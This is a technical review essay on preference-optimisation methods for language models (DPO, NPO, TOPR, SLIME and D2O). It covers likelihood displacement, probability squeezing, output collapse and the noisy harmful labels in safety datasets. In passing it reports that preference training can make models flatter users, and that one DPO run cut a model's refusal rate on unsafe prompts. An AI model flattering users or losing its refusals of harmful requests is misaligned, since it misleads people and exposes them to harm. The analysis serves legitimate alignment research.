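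DPO avoids squeezing in the toy model because lowering C adds $\pi_i$ to each logit and raising B subtracts it again. But a language model predicts each token from the text before it, so the terms cancel only where the two responses have the same preceding text. After they diverge, the rest of the rejected response follows text that never occurs in the preferred one, so nothing directly offsets the downward push there.

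Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many alternative responses, including paraphrases and answers to other questions. During off-policy DPO, nearly all of these responses became less likely. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised that of the preferred responses. These tokens may not form a good answer together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability is one reason models start repeating phrases.

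Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO, so that rejected responses become more likely before DPO makes them less likely. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on preferred responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, its win rates fell to 67% and 54%. The extra fine-tuning data did not help by itself, which supports their explanation.

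Later work attributes the damage to how training pushes down rejected responses, not to the use of rejected responses itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes squeezing to improperly applied gradient ascent. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes it to rejected responses that the model can already easily tell apart from preferred ones. DPO's weight reduces the gradient from these responses, but often not by enough.

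### Slowing gradient ascent down

Gradient ascent, the unlearning method that minimises log π of the unwanted text, has no such weight. In the toy model, C's logit keeps falling by almost 1 per step even after C's probability is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute catastrophic collapse to this. They prove that, in a logistic regression model, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

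Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

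The weight is 1 at the start, when the policy and the reference model agree, and approaches zero as the unwanted text becomes unlikely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the logistic regression model, the distance under NPO grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The theorem assumes that there are no more examples than parameters and that the examples barely overlap.

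NPO slows the damage in the toy model but doesn't change the end result. Five NPO steps against C bring A to 73% with β = 1 and to 91% with β = 0.1, compared with 94% for gradient ascent. With one rejected response, NPO's weight rescales the whole gradient, so for small steps both methods follow the same path at different speeds. NPO with β = 1 would need roughly 300 steps to bring A to 94%, which gives a developer far longer to stop training. With many examples, the paths can differ because NPO shifts weight to the examples that the model has not yet forgotten.

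On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Zhang and colleagues compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the authors to be forgotten. They counted unlearning as meaningful if a statistical test found no clear difference between the two (p > 0.05). When the models had to forget 5% of authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss (ordinary training on the data the model should keep) passed and kept most of the model's general ability. This combination also worked at 50% and 90% when the retain loss had a large enough weight.

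Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forgetting as well as general ability, although a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again in that test. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the facts, so the model answers fluently but wrongly, as a retrained model would. Gradient ascent still deteriorated with the same retain loss, so anchoring the model to good data doesn't make up for a downward push that never weakens.

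### Stored failures and fresh ones

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failed responses, often without collapse. The explanation in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) depends on where the failures come from. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. If rewards are +1 and −1 and the samples come from a fixed distribution μ, it maximises

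$$\sum_{y\ \mathrm{good}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \mathrm{bad}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The sum over good responses has a maximum, but the term for bad responses grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches zero. The objective therefore has no optimum, and training keeps pushing the probabilities of bad responses down indefinitely.

A policy that generates its own samples rarely produces a response that has become unlikely. In the toy model, C's share of fresh samples falls from 15% to 1% as its probability drops, and the average push against it shrinks accordingly. A stored dataset contains C as often as before, so the push doesn't shrink in this way.

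Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) imitates this on stored data. It multiplies the gradient of each bad response by π/μ, capped at 1, and leaves good responses at full weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this keeps the objective bounded, and that the objective becomes unbounded if the weight on bad responses has any minimum above zero.

TOPR and NPO give bad responses similar weights, though their derivations differ. If μ is the reference model and $r = \pi/\mu$, TOPR weights a bad response by $r$ up to the cap, and NPO with β = 1 weights it by $2r/(1+r)$, or about $2r$ when $r$ is small. With a smaller β, NPO's weight falls much more slowly. For a response that has become 1,000 times less likely, TOPR's weight is 0.001, whereas NPO's weight with β = 0.1 is still two-thirds of its initial value. Long responses reach low weights sooner. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% less likely,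 $r$ is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and even with β = 0.1, NPO's weight falls to 0.22.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training question, then trained it on those solutions without a KL penalty. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, with mostly degenerate outputs by the end. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that stops learning from samples whose probability has changed too much, made little progress. DPO did well, but TOPR did clearly better. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's accuracy.

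Discarding the failures would also have prevented collapse, but training only on correct solutions gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The best results came when correct solutions made up about 10–20% of the effective training weight. Failures therefore contain useful information, at least in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is wrong. Preference labels are noisier, and a response that loses a comparison may still be good.

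Common safeguards can hide a method's instability. TOPR performed just as well without the cap on its weights under default settings, which included a limit on the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and used data with 60% failures, 31% of the uncapped version's outputs were invalid, compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR with the cap still improved on the base model under those conditions.

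### When the preferred response falls too

Sampling responses from the model itself does not prevent likelihood displacement. In the experiment where Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, Razin and colleagues had the model write both responses to each unsafe prompt. The model already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Much of the DPO training therefore went toward making one refusal less likely than another. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model trained in the same way, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

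The last layer of the network shows how this can happen. A language model summarises the text so far as a hidden vector $h$, and each token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$. The token's logit is their inner product, $\langle W_v, h\rangle$. To prefer token + to token −, a DPO step moves $h$ along $W_+ - W_-$, which changes every token's logit:

$$\Delta z_v \propto \langle W_v,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle$$

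In this invented example, the token vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". They stay fixed here, although training changes them too. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving $h$ by that amount leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities were 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", they become 53%, 46% and 0.4%. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown as intended, but probability has shifted to the opposite answer, "Yes". This happens because the subtraction cancels what the two negative words have in common, and the remaining direction happens to favour "Yes".

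For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_k h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$ are the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the preferred and rejected response. A high score means the two responses have similar representations, and it predicts that the preferred one will lose probability. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had more displacement. In groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had been proposed earlier as a predictor, did not predict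 displacement.

This suggests cleaning the data before changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. DPO also worked, without causing displacement, on human-labelled responses from a range of other models, although Ren and Sutherland's account treats such off-policy data as more dangerous. In this experiment, a clear difference between the two responses mattered more than whether the model had written them.

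### A shift that the loss barely registers

Squeezing and displacement move probability to responses that are already likely or that have related representations. Neither readily explains why a model would repeat a meaningless token. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a third mechanism. Training adds nearly the same vector $b$, which they call the common-mode offset, to the final hidden state at every position, regardless of the prompt or response.

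The offset adds $\langle W_v, b\rangle$ to the logit of token $v$ at every position. If one token's vector aligns closely with $b$, that token eventually becomes more likely than whatever the model would otherwise have predicted. The preferred and rejected responses lose probability at almost the same rate, so a ranking loss, which depends only on the difference between their scores, hardly changes. In four runs that collapsed, the offset lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 natural-log units (nats) per token but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

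Their main experiments used a loss that ranks lists of responses by average log-probability per token, without a reference model. After training on driving decisions, Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But a single token, "textt", had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost, and almost every output repeated it. Of 17 base-model lineages trained this way, 14 collapsed within six times the standard training budget. Most of the tokens that took over had started far behind the model's usual choices, typically by 17 to 39 nats. In the toy model, this corresponds to D rising from almost nothing, which squeezing cannot produce.

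The evidence that the offset causes the collapse is strong. When Li and colleagues added it to an untouched base model, the model collapsed in the same way, but adding random vectors of the same length did not cause collapse. In a collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's contribution to the logits reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to zero on 60 new prompts.

Standard DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Only 1% of its outputs were degenerate, and a reward model scored its responses above the starting model's 66% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the margin at which each loss's gradient nearly vanishes. For a logistic loss, this happens when β times the margin reaches about 5. With scores averaged over tokens and β = 0.12, the margin must reach 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO sums the scores of all tokens,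 so with β = 0.1 and responses of 182 tokens, the margin must reach only 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token.

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not stop the collapse, so the reference model was not what protected DPO. SimPO, which also averages over tokens but uses a larger β, has a demand of about 2.4 nats. Starting from base models, it collapsed only when Li and colleagues tripled the training and updated all the parameters, although its outputs had deteriorated well before that. The figure of 14 out of 17 therefore applies to a loss with an unusually high demand and is weak evidence of how often DPO fails.

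D2O's loss also depends on a difference, between two average rewards, so in principle a shared shift could grow under it too, but Li and colleagues did not test it. Like DPO, D2O uses log-ratios of whole responses as rewards, so at the same β its demand should be similarly low.

Accurate ranking does not show that a model has avoided this damage. Across 17 models that Li and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, those that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce worse responses according to two separate reward models, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The offset may be a better warning sign. In seven of nine lineages with regular snapshots, the token that later dominated was already among the eight that the offset favoured most, in one case 1,200 steps before it became dominant.

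### Supporting the preferred response

An obvious way to address all these failures is to reward the preferred response directly. Pang and colleagues (2024) add a term to the loss that raises that response's likelihood, as supervised fine-tuning does. DPO-Positive (2024) instead penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

How well a likelihood term works depends on its weight. If training lowers log π(C) in the toy model and also raises log π(B) with weight λ, the logits change by

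$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big((1-\lambda)\,\pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i=C] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[i=B]\big)$$

With λ = 1, the squeezing term vanishes and five unit steps take B, the preferred response, to 99%, so a large λ narrows the model onto that response. With λ = 0.1, B still falls from 30% to 17% while A climbs to 83%, because B gains on A at the first step only if λ is above one-sixth.

Adding a likelihood term has had mixed results in real models. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusals more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it did not stop the offset from concentrating on one token. After three times the standard training, Llama-2-7B still had 71% of the displaced probability on one rare token with a likelihood term of weight 1, and 81% with DPO-Positive.

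But those percentages were measured at positions in rejected responses, which the model would seldom generate itself. Only 2% of the samples generated by the model with the likelihood term were degenerate, compared with 24% for DPO-Positive. Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed if either its probabilities or its samples fail, so "the likelihood term did not prevent collapse" is true by their definition but would mislead someone who cares mainly about outputs.

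The paper's own remedy keeps the likelihood term, excludes the offset from part of the loss, and penalises the offset's size or its effect on the vocabulary. This prevented a single rare token from dominating in all four base models tested, with little loss of ranking accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, however, 6–12% of samples were still degenerate, more than with the likelihood term alone.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a likelihood term with limits on how hard training can push. SLIME (Stabilized Likelihood Implicit Margin Enforcement) stops widening the gap once the preferred response leads by 1.5 nats per token. It also penalises very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response:

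$$\mathcal{L}_l = \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t \mid x) - \delta\big)^{p}\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$, a smooth version of $\max(u, 0)$. With their setting of δ = 1.25, the penalty rises quickly once a token's probability falls below about 29%. The penalty is meant to protect the ordinary grammar and sound reasoning that rejected responses often contain. Mouiche and Bahi's gradient-gated version of DPO also targets rejected responses, by weakening the push that lowers their probability.

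Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and scored them on two chat benchmarks.

| Model | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench with every model. On Arena-Hard, DPO led on Llama3.2-3B and SLIME led by a similar amount on Gemma3-4B, while the gap on Qwen3-4B was well within the margin of error. On Qwen3-4B, SLIME only matched the pretrained model's MT-Bench score of 5.95. On Gemma3-4B, removing the likelihood term from the loss did the most harm, reducing the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the penalty on low probabilities reduced it to 5.74. These scores support using the loss terms together, but they are only indirect evidence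 about displacement.

### What negative learning contributes

If lowering the probability of rejected responses is this risky, a developer might want to leave it out. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, a different group from the one behind multi-sample DPO, examined what would be lost. They took responses from the fully trained model and went back through its earlier checkpoints. At each one, they measured whether the upward and downward parts of the loss were moving the model towards those final responses. The measure is the inner product of two gradients:

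$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the final responses and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the training loss under study. A positive value means that a small step on $\mathcal{L}$ makes the final responses more likely.

Under NPO, the downward push moved the model steadily towards its final responses, which is consistent with the squeezing account. Under DPO, the upward push accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, the downward push moved the model away from its final responses early in training but towards them later, when the upward push began to move it away. In the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, the downward push mostly counteracted the upward one, which may keep the model exploring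 alternatives.

A component that opposes the final responses is not necessarily harmful, since those responses may not be the best available. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the downward push early in DPO training and, in a separate run, the upward push late in training. Both changes lowered the win rate. Each component seems to limit the other, so removing the downward push to avoid squeezing can also lower the win rate.

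Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that shifts weight from the upward to the downward push as training proceeds. It improved on standard DPO in every model they tested, up to Llama3-8B. Taken to its extremes, though, such a schedule would remove the same components whose removal hurt in the earlier test, and it would end with only the downward push, leaving nothing to offset the squeezing effect. The gains probably depend on how quickly the weights shift and on stopping at the right time, and the team chose both settings and checkpoints on held-out data.

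## Learning from rejected responses alone: Distributional Dispreference Optimization

D2O replaces the responses that people preferred with the model's own. Duan and colleagues give three reasons: preferred responses in safety datasets are noisy, people identify bad responses more reliably than good ones, and a model that can already follow instructions is helpful enough without further examples. Their data support the first claim well and the second only weakly. Whether the third holds depends on the model.

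### Harmful answers on the preferred side

The training data come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to provocative questions. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, describe how crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe and then ranked the answers to each question. One answer is safe and the other unsafe in 37.24% of the pairs, both are safe in 15.68%, and both are unsafe in 47.08%. Safe answers always rank above unsafe ones, so nearly half of the preferred answers are labelled unsafe. In one pair that Duan and colleagues print, a user asks how to sneak drugs onto a plane, and the two answers differ mainly in the hiding place they suggest.

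HH-RLHF has the same problem. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the preferred conversations in its harmlessness portion. They judged 43.7% harmful and another 44.5% unhelpful, for instance because the model repeated the question or produced nonsense. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. The crowdworkers had to pick the less harmful of two responses, and often neither was good, so few of their choices were mistakes.

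Duan and colleagues also ran a toxicity classifier on the preferred responses. Their table says it flagged 33.88% as toxic in HH-RLHF and 8.03% in PKU-SafeRLHF, but their appendix swaps the two figures. The appendix is probably right. The classifier flagged 40.71% of all PKU-SafeRLHF responses, so if it flagged only 8.03% of the preferred ones, it must have flagged about 73% of the rejected ones. That seems too high, because it flagged only 46.65% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. If it flagged 33.88% of the preferred responses, the rate for the rejected ones would be 47.5%, which is much more believable.

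Other measures also show little difference between preferred and rejected responses. A reward model scored the preferred response higher in 55% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the average gap was 0.27, against a standard deviation of about 1.5. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators in 47.6% of pairs and GPT-3.5 in 56%. These judges also make errors, so not all of the disagreement is label noise.

A clear problem with the noise is that a pair of unsafe answers contains no example of a safe one, so training on it mostly teaches the model to prefer one style of unsafe answer to another. Duan and colleagues argue that the noise matters because DPO learns to imitate harmful preferred responses. This is a little too simple, since the preferred response often loses probability under DPO too.

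Instead of discarding all the preferred responses, a developer could keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. This would leave roughly 110,000 of the 297,394 training pairs. Duan and colleagues' baselines do not include DPO on such a subset. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a similar method, which drops pairs with a low-quality preferred response as training proceeds.

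*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits how good a model DPO can produce, while making the rejected responses worse helps little once the two differ enough. This agrees with Duan and colleagues' belief that noise does more harm in the preferred responses, but it also implies that clean preferred responses are more valuable than rejected ones. If the same reasoning applies to D2O, the quality of the model's own samples limits how good the trained model can be.

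### How reliably people identify bad responses

To support their second claim, Duan and colleagues cite psychological research on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. They add that a good response must be free of every kind of harm, so a single fault is enough to make a response bad.

Their direct test is weak. They used responses that annotators had labelled unsafe as negatives, and the classifier flagged 46.65% of these, compared with 40.71% of the whole dataset. The gap between unsafe and safe responses is somewhat larger, because the whole dataset includes the unsafe ones. About 55% of the labels in BeaverTails are "unsafe", and if the same share applies here, the classifier flagged about a third of the safe responses. But it still disagreed with more than half of the "unsafe" labels, so either the labels or the classifier must often be wrong, and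 we can't tell which from this comparison.

Agreement between annotators is better evidence. Ji and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement on both tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are roughly 0.63 and 0.22.

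People label single answers much more consistently than they rank pairs. This is a reason to use labels instead of rankings, but not a reason to learn from rejected responses alone. Annotators who can pick out unsafe answers can pick out safe ones just as well, and a developer could use those as the preferred side. Bad answers may even be harder to agree on. In a smaller test, human annotators, GPT-4 and a classifier judged four models' answers to 140 prompts, and they disagreed more about the two models that gave more unsafe answers.

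Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the noise in their rejected responses.

### What the starting model can already do

The third claim is that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers) has already made the model helpful, so the remaining task is to remove harm. Their main test model, Alpaca-7B, is not a strong example, since it scored 38.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. The claim is more plausible for Phi-3-mini, a smaller model they also trained, which scored 71.5%.

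D2O requires more than general ability, because the model must be able to write safe and useful answers to the same provocative prompts on which people rejected its answers. Ji and colleagues used Alpaca-7B to write the answers in the first version of their dataset, and 57% of the labels were "unsafe". Without guidance, the model would often produce harmful anchors.

### The loss

For each prompt, the loss sets $K$ self-generated responses against one rejected response:

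$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\bar\rho - \alpha\,\rho_l)\big]$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average log-ratio of the self-generated responses and $\rho_l$ is the log-ratio of the rejected one:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{r^-}(y_i \mid x)\big], \qquad \rho_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{r^+}(y_l \mid x)$$

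| Symbol | Meaning | In the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | prompt | 14,016 prompts |
| $y_l$ | rejected response | one per prompt |
| $y_i$ | self-generated response, drawn from $\pi_r$ | eleven per prompt ($K = 11$) |
| $\pi_\theta$ | policy | starts as Alpaca-7B |
| $\pi_{r^-}$ | reference model for the samples, meant to be the more harmful one | original Alpaca-7B |
| $\pi_{r^+}$ | reference model for the rejected response, meant to be the less harmful one | original Alpaca-7B |
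| $\pi_r$ | source of the samples, meant to be a mixture of snapshots | mostly original Alpaca-7B |
| $\beta$, $\alpha$ | strength of the upward and downward terms | 0.1 each |

Suppose three samples have log-ratios of 4, −1 and 0, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −10. The samples average 1 and contribute 0.1 to the margin, and the rejected response contributes 1.0, so the margin is 1.1 and the loss is 0.29. Most of the margin comes from pushing the rejected response down. The loss would be the same if the samples' log-ratios had all stayed at 0 and the rejected response's had fallen to −11.

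The gradient shows what the two reference models do:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[w\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \alpha \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The weight $w$ is the sigmoid of the negated margin. The reference models appear only in $w$, so for a given prompt they affect the size of a step but not its direction. If $\pi_{r^+}$ is a later, safer snapshot, it gives the rejected response a lower probability than the original model did. The policy then has to lower its own probability for that response further to reach the same margin, so $w$ stays large for longer. In the main experiments, Duan and colleagues used the original model for both references to save computation, so this effect doesn't occur there.

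All $K$ samples share one weight, and each receives $1/K$ of the upward push. With eleven samples, a single harmful one receives only $1/11$ of it. Duan and colleagues describe this averaging as smoothing out noise. It works well against occasional harmful samples but does not help if the model is consistently harmful. If 40% of the samples are harmful, they receive 40% of the push, however many samples there are.

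### A distribution on one side only

Duan and colleagues derive the loss by starting from the distributional control method of Khalifa and colleagues. They replace its target proportions with the requirement that people prefer the policy's output as a whole to the rejected responses as a whole. They define the reward of a distribution as the average reward of its responses, then put the two averages into the Bradley–Terry formula. The derivation therefore assumes the averaging. On this basis, they claim that D2O's preference model is an upper bound on the one in DPO.

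If the two reference models differ, or if α differs from β, the normalising term $Z(x)$ does not cancel as it does in DPO. Duan and colleagues drop the constant that this leaves inside the logistic function. Like the reference models, the constant would change only the weight, and it cancels under the settings of their main experiments.

The gap between theory and practice is larger for the rejected responses. The derivation averages over $M$ rejected responses to each prompt, but the loss uses $M = 1$, so D2O is distribution-level for the model's samples but instance-level for the rejected responses. More rejected responses were probably available, since BeaverTails has about six different answers per prompt and more than half of its labels are "unsafe".

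This choice makes the method depend more on the claim that rejected labels are reliable. If annotators wrongly label a harmless answer unsafe, no other rejected response to that prompt dilutes the mistake, and the loss pushes down the answer's probability with eleven times the coefficient of any one sample.

### Where the samples come from

Before training, Duan and colleagues had Alpaca-7B answer every prompt eleven times, each time with a different moral instruction before the question. One instruction was to avoid anything dangerous, illegal, racist or sexist, another was to give an answer suitable for children, and another was to use the tone of a caring friend. They adapted the instructions from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. This produced 154,176 responses, eleven for each of the 14,016 rejected responses.

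During training, the model sees only the question, without the instructions, and learns to make the response it gave under instruction more likely. In the toy model, sampling without instructions would return C, the harmful answer, 15% of the time, so raising the probability of the samples would partly counteract lowering the probability of the rejected response. If an instruction reduced C to 2% and raised B, the helpful answer, to 70%, training on the samples would move the policy towards B.

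The anchors therefore hold the model where it was and also carry positive, human-written guidance about what a good answer looks like. "Rejected responses alone" accurately describes the human labels, but people also contributed this guidance. Duan and colleagues list the dependence on instructions as a limitation, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the instructions as principles that carry human priors.

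During a 200-step warm-up, the policy learns from the stored samples. After that, it generates new samples at steps that are powers of two, so the intervals grow longer. For each rejected response involved, two new responses replace stored ones.

These fresh samples must be rare. If a batch contains 32 prompts, as in the DPO runs whose settings D2O shares, the single pass over the data takes 438 steps. Counting powers of two from the end of the warm-up gives eight rounds of sampling, and counting from the start of training gives one. If each round covers just the current batch, eight rounds replace about 500 of the 154,176 stored responses. Duan and colleagues say they generated most samples in advance because sampling during training was slow. Nearly all the anchors in these experiments came from the starting model, although in theory they come from a mixture of snapshots that improves as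 training proceeds.

The samples also add computation to each step, because D2O processes twelve responses per prompt, compared with two for DPO. Duan and colleagues trained D2O for one pass over the data and DPO for three, so D2O processed twice as many responses in total, not counting the computation needed to generate the samples.

### What is left without the samples

If we delete the self-generated responses from the loss, only the rejected term remains. With one reference model it becomes

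$$-\log \sigma\left(-\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

because $-\log\sigma(-t) = \log(1+e^t)$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the NPO loss. D2O can thus be read as NPO with anchors added inside the logistic function.

Duan and colleagues dismiss the reduced form because they say it leads to catastrophic collapse. That is too harsh, since NPO slows collapse considerably, but it does not control where the lost probability goes, which is the purpose of the self-generated samples. Because the samples are inside the logistic function, making them more likely also increases the margin and lowers the weight, which eases the push against the rejected response. A separate likelihood term outside the function would not do this directly.

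### The wider case for negative feedback

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, offers a general reason why methods like D2O should work. Its title refers to improving something by removing what is wrong with it. When people choose the better of two responses, they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities, and the right balance depends on who is asking. A binary choice loses most of this information, so a model may learn a superficial cue instead, such as agreement with the user. This would explain why preference training encourages flattery.

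Prohibitions, by contrast, can in Cheng's view be checked without knowing everything else that people value. For example, a response either contains a factual error or does not. Prohibitions also accumulate, since each new one can only remove responses from the permitted set. With enough of them, Cheng argues, the remaining responses are approximately acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it.

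The argument fits some tasks better than others. Cheng's most striking example is Negative Sample Reinforcement, which penalises wrong solutions to mathematics problems without rewarding correct ones. It matched PPO and GRPO on the MATH and AIME benchmarks, where a program can check the answer.

Harm has no such sharp boundary. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers disagreed about safety labels 18% of the time. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF had no definition of harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that the workers' attempts to provoke harmful answers covered topics from violent crime to what one would write in alphabet soup.

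A rejected response is also only an example of a violation, rather than a stated prohibition, and its label does not show which part was wrong. The answers in the first version of BeaverTails average 61 words, and D2O lowers the probability of the whole answer, including ordinary phrases that a safe answer would also need. A model has to infer the rule from many such examples, much as it would infer a preference from many comparisons.

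The main objection to learning from rejected responses alone is that they do not show the model what to do instead. Each prohibition can shrink the set of permitted responses, but the model's behaviour within that set stays undetermined. A model that refuses every request or outputs gibberish breaks no rule against harmful content. To exclude these behaviours, a developer would have to forbid unhelpfulness, which is as hard to define as helpfulness.

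Cheng answers that pretraining makes up for this. As training suppresses bad responses, probability moves to alternatives that the model already assigns a reasonably high probability. But those alternatives may not be good. In the toy model, pushing down the harmful answer nearly eliminated the helpful one as well. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify by what to avoid, and would keep preference learning for them.

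Cheng counts D2O among the successes of purely negative training, but it fits poorly there because it trains on eleven responses to imitate for every one to avoid. The instructions used to produce those eleven also describe what the model should do instead. If D2O works, it shows that a developer can train a model without human-preferred responses, which is a weaker claim than training one without positive examples.

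## Whether comparing averages bounds or improves on comparing pairs

D2O averages the rewards of its anchors and compares the average with the rejected response's reward. Duan and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this to comparing pairs. The first is a theorem that relates D2O's preference model to DPO's, but the theorem is false as stated, and its correct version does not favour averaging. The second is that averaging smooths out harmful samples. This is partly right, but it depends on which anchors have low rewards and why.

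### How a distribution gets a reward

The theory starts from the optimal RLHF policy, here called $p$, with $\pi_r$ for the original model and $r^*$ for the true reward. Duan and colleagues look for a policy that approximates $p$ under the constraint $\phi(p) > \phi(\mu)$. Here $\mu$ is the distribution of rejected responses and $\phi$ measures how much people like a distribution as a whole. Lemma 1 states that, if $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy,

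$$r^*(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_r(y)} + \beta \log Z, \qquad \phi^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right]$$

The formula for $r^*$ is the one behind DPO. To get the formula for $\phi^*$, Duan and colleagues write the problem as minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \big[\phi(p) - \phi(\mu)\big]$$

The KL term is smallest when $\pi_\theta = p$, which gives $r^*$. The paper then defines $\phi$ as the expected reward over a distribution, citing Khalifa and colleagues. The formula for $\phi^*$ is just this definition with $r^*$ substituted and a constant dropped.

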